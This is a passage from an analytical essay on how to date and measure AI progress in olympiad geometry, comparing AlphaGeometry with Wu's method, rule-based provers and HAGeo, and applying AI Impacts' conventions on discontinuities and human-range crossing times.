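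The chess experiment, which was designed for a different purpose, ran a modern program on old hardware. It found that Stockfish 8 would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov on a 1997 home computer, about ten years before home programs actually did. The hardware for chess at that level therefore existed before the algorithms. In geometry, both the algorithm and the hardware existed by about 2000, but nobody had translated the problems and run the test.

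### Should an undemonstrated ability count?

*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts, counts the best known result at each date, not the best possible one. If progress happened at some point between 2010 and 2015, it enters the record in 2015. By this rule, machines reached the average contestant's level in January 2024.

The group's studies of how long AI takes to cross the human range use a different convention. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) found that Go programs were better than human beginners by 1987, but the early data were too poor to give an exact date because programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no ratings. The study therefore gave the start as "<1987" and the crossing time as more than 30 years. Applied to geometry, this approach gives a start no later than January 2024 and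 a crossing time of at least three months. This is more honest because the first test of an ability only shows the latest date by which it appeared.

The better convention depends on what one wants to learn. Dates of demonstration are better for measuring how much warning the public will get before machines pass the best humans. In olympiad geometry, the warning lasted between three and 13 months, and it would have been no longer if JGEX had been capable of the same proofs since 2008 without anyone knowing. But a high score after a long period without tests is misleading for someone studying how fast the underlying technology improves, because the improvement happened earlier.

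One workable rule is to count an undemonstrated ability from the date when a user could have demonstrated it with existing software and no new code. Without such a limit, the results become absurd. Somebody could probably have built DD+AR in 2000, and perhaps HAGeo too, given enough computers, so machines would have had "gold-medal ability" at a time when nobody knew how to write the program. Under the rule, Wu's 15 dates from 2008, as does whatever score Wu's method would have reached in combination with the deductive database. DD+AR dates from January 2024 and HAGeo from December 2025. The rule is still somewhat generous, because translating 26 problems into JGEX's format by hand took skill and a reason to try.

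### The jump compared with the earlier trend

The share of the human range that AlphaGeometry's step covered measures the step's size, but not whether it was unusually fast. AI Impacts measures that by how many years a jump puts a technology ahead of its previous trend. If a technology improves by two units per year, then jumps by 200 units five years after the last record, it has made 100 years' progress in five years and is 95 years ahead of trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a jump moderately discontinuous if it puts the technology ten to 100 years ahead, and a large discontinuity if it puts it further ahead than that.

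The method needs at least two earlier data points to establish a trend. The main candidates before AlphaGeometry are the deductive database in 2000, which solved seven problems, and Wu's method in JGEX in 2008. The result depends on which score for Wu's method one accepts.

| | Wu's method at 10 | Wu's method at 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems gained, 2000 to 2008 | 3 | 8 |
| Problems gained per year | 0.375 | 1 |
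| Problems gained by AlphaGeometry | 15 | 10 |
| Equivalent years of earlier progress | 40 | 10 |
| Years since 2008 | 16 | 16 |
| Size of discontinuity | 24 years | None |

AlphaGeometry is a moderate discontinuity with the original score, but with the corrected score it arrived six years later than the trend predicted. Although the correction made no difference to AlphaGeometry's share of the human range, it reverses the result here because it makes the earlier progress look faster and the jump smaller.

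Neither result deserves much trust. Chou was running Wu's method in the 1980s, and if its score is dated to that decade, the deductive database's score of seven was never a record. That would leave only one earlier point, so there would be no earlier rate to compare with. AI Impacts also excludes points when it suspects that earlier data are missing, and they clearly are here.

Progress is easier to measure in fields with regular tests. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has published a yearly rating list since 1984, and AI Impacts found no jump in it worth more than ten years of progress up to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, was not such a jump either when compared with the contest's previous two years. AlexNet is known as a breakthrough, as AlphaGeometry is, but ImageNet had recorded the scores of AlexNet's predecessors when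 they were new. Geometry provers had no such contest, so a large part of AlphaGeometry's apparent jump may be 16 years of unrecorded progress.

### Crossing times in other fields

AI Impacts usually measures the human range from a beginner to the best human player. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* and its companion studies, AI took decades to cross that range in every board game studied.

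| Task | Range | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 |
| ImageNet image classification | Untrained to trained human | 3 |

The figures come from three 2020 publications by AI Impacts (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*), Grace's study of Go, and a summary of the StarCraft study by AI Impacts (2020).

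The range of human skill measured on IMO-AG-30 is much narrower than in the board games. Countries send their best students to the IMO, so the "average contestant" is already far better at geometry than nearly everyone of the same age. Comparing AlphaGeometry's few months with the 49 years for chess would make progress in geometry look exceptionally fast only because the measurement starts near the top of human skill.

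A fairer comparison starts in 1959, when Gelernter's machine proved theorems from school textbooks. If that counts as beginner level and TongGeometry's perfect score in December 2024 as the end, machines took about 65 years to cross the human range in geometry, longer than they took in chess. This figure is rough because the tests at the two ends are so different. It does suggest that progress was slow overall, but that the last part, which AlphaGeometry finished, looks fast against almost any baseline from before 2024.

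Researchers have also begun to put many tests on one scale, which makes a crossing date less dependent on any single baseline. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places groups of people on the same ability scale as AI models, using the groups' scores on technical and scientific benchmarks. It then draws a trend through the top three models at each date and notes when the trend passes each group. The trend passes the average human in December 2022 and the expert in the relevant field in May 2025, 29 months later. Because the trend draws on several systems, one badly run test, such as the first run of Wu's method, would distort the result less.

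Geometry provers would be hard to fit into this scheme. Most groups of people in the Lab's data have only two to four scores, and for geometry the human averages exist only for IMO problems. The scheme also assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for all people and models. Wu's method fits that assumption poorly, since it proved Problem 3 from 2021, which comes from one of the hardest positions on the exam, but left half the set unsolved. Its score of 15 and the average contestant's 15.2 therefore reflect very different abilities.

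The Lab dealt with a similar problem by removing eight benchmarks that people find easy and models find hard. A later version, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), instead separates four kinds of ability, each with its own crossing dates. By the summer of 2026, models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge but were just reaching the level of skilled non-specialists on tasks that require acting over many steps. Four of the ten runs of the calculation also placed the human groups differently, which moved some dates by months or years. More elaborate statistics still require a choice of baseline, though they make it less arbitrary.

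### Did the headline overstate neural progress?

Trinh and colleagues wrote that AlphaGeometry brought geometry provers "from below human level to near gold-medallist level". "Below human level" is accurate for any single prover that existed before 2024, even with the corrected score for Wu's method, but it is probably wrong for two old provers run side by side.

The headline comparison of 25 problems with ten exaggerates what the neural network achieved. Wu's method solves five more problems when it is run properly, and the new engine with Chou's written rules solves another three without machine learning. That leaves seven of the 15-problem difference for the network. Even seven may be too many, because *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* points out that the written rules add points to a figure only when it matches a fixed pattern.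 HAGeo's more flexible rules do much better, although with a different engine.

Trinh and colleagues reported the stronger baseline openly. They included the 18 in their results table and called it the strongest baseline in the text. They also presented DD+AR as a contribution of its own. Readers could have worked out most of this breakdown in January 2024, apart from the error in Wu's score, but only from the full paper, not from the abstract or press coverage.

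The paper sets algebraic methods aside because computer algebra is "not of interest to AI research", where the aim is to find more human-like and general ways of proving theorems. On that view, Wu's method is the wrong comparison, which makes the choice of headline odd. The best older program of the same kind as AlphaGeometry was the deductive database with written rules, which solved nine problems, and the best contemporary one solved 18. Zhang and colleagues also dismissed Wu's method, calling it unreadable and too demanding of time and memory. The complaint about time and memory fits the 11 problems on which the laptop ran out of memory, but not the 14 that took less than five seconds.

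The best argument for AlphaGeometry is how its network learned, rather than the size of the gap. The network started with no knowledge of geometry and saw no human proofs, yet it learned to place auxiliary points better than expert-written rules did. Trinh and colleagues argued that the method could work in other parts of mathematics. It needs a formal way to describe the objects, a generator of random starting assumptions, an engine that draws conclusions from them, and a way to trace each conclusion back to what it required. HAGeo's search for coincidences among lines and circles has no obvious equivalent in number theory, for example. If the goal is general methods, one that solves 25 problems may be worth more than a specialised method that solves 28.

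This argument is sound as far as it goes, but the paper offers little evidence of generality. The team gave examples of useful auxiliary constructions in four other areas and worked through an inequality from the 1964 IMO to show how it would fit. They ran no experiments outside geometry and acknowledged that building the engines and formal languages for other areas would be difficult. The systems that later reached gold level on the whole contest took a different approach. They were general language models that wrote proofs in ordinary language.

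Another practical argument for neural guidance is that a purely symbolic search can become inefficient as auxiliary constructions multiply the possibilities, as Zhu and colleagues note. HAGeo's results on the hardest problems are consistent with this. Of the 65 problems rated 5 or higher in HAGeo's test set, it solved six with 2,048 attempts and only nine with four times as many. But AlphaGeometry solved two of the 65, so its network had not overcome the difficulty either.

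In April 2024, Sinha and colleagues wrote that it might be feasible to outperform AlphaGeometry with purely traditional methods, and they attributed their own modest results to the limits of existing software. HAGeo outperformed AlphaGeometry with such methods 20 months later, and also solved the geometry problems from the 2024 and 2025 IMOs in under 20 seconds each.

This partly confirmed what Sinha and colleagues had argued. They had mainly favored algebraic methods, and Wu's method still has a score of 15. But in the workshop version of their paper, they also called improving rule-based methods a potentially exciting direction, and HAGeo is a rule-based method. It is traditional in that it uses no neural network to find proofs, but it is recent, and its developers adapted its algebraic reasoning module from AlphaGeometry's.
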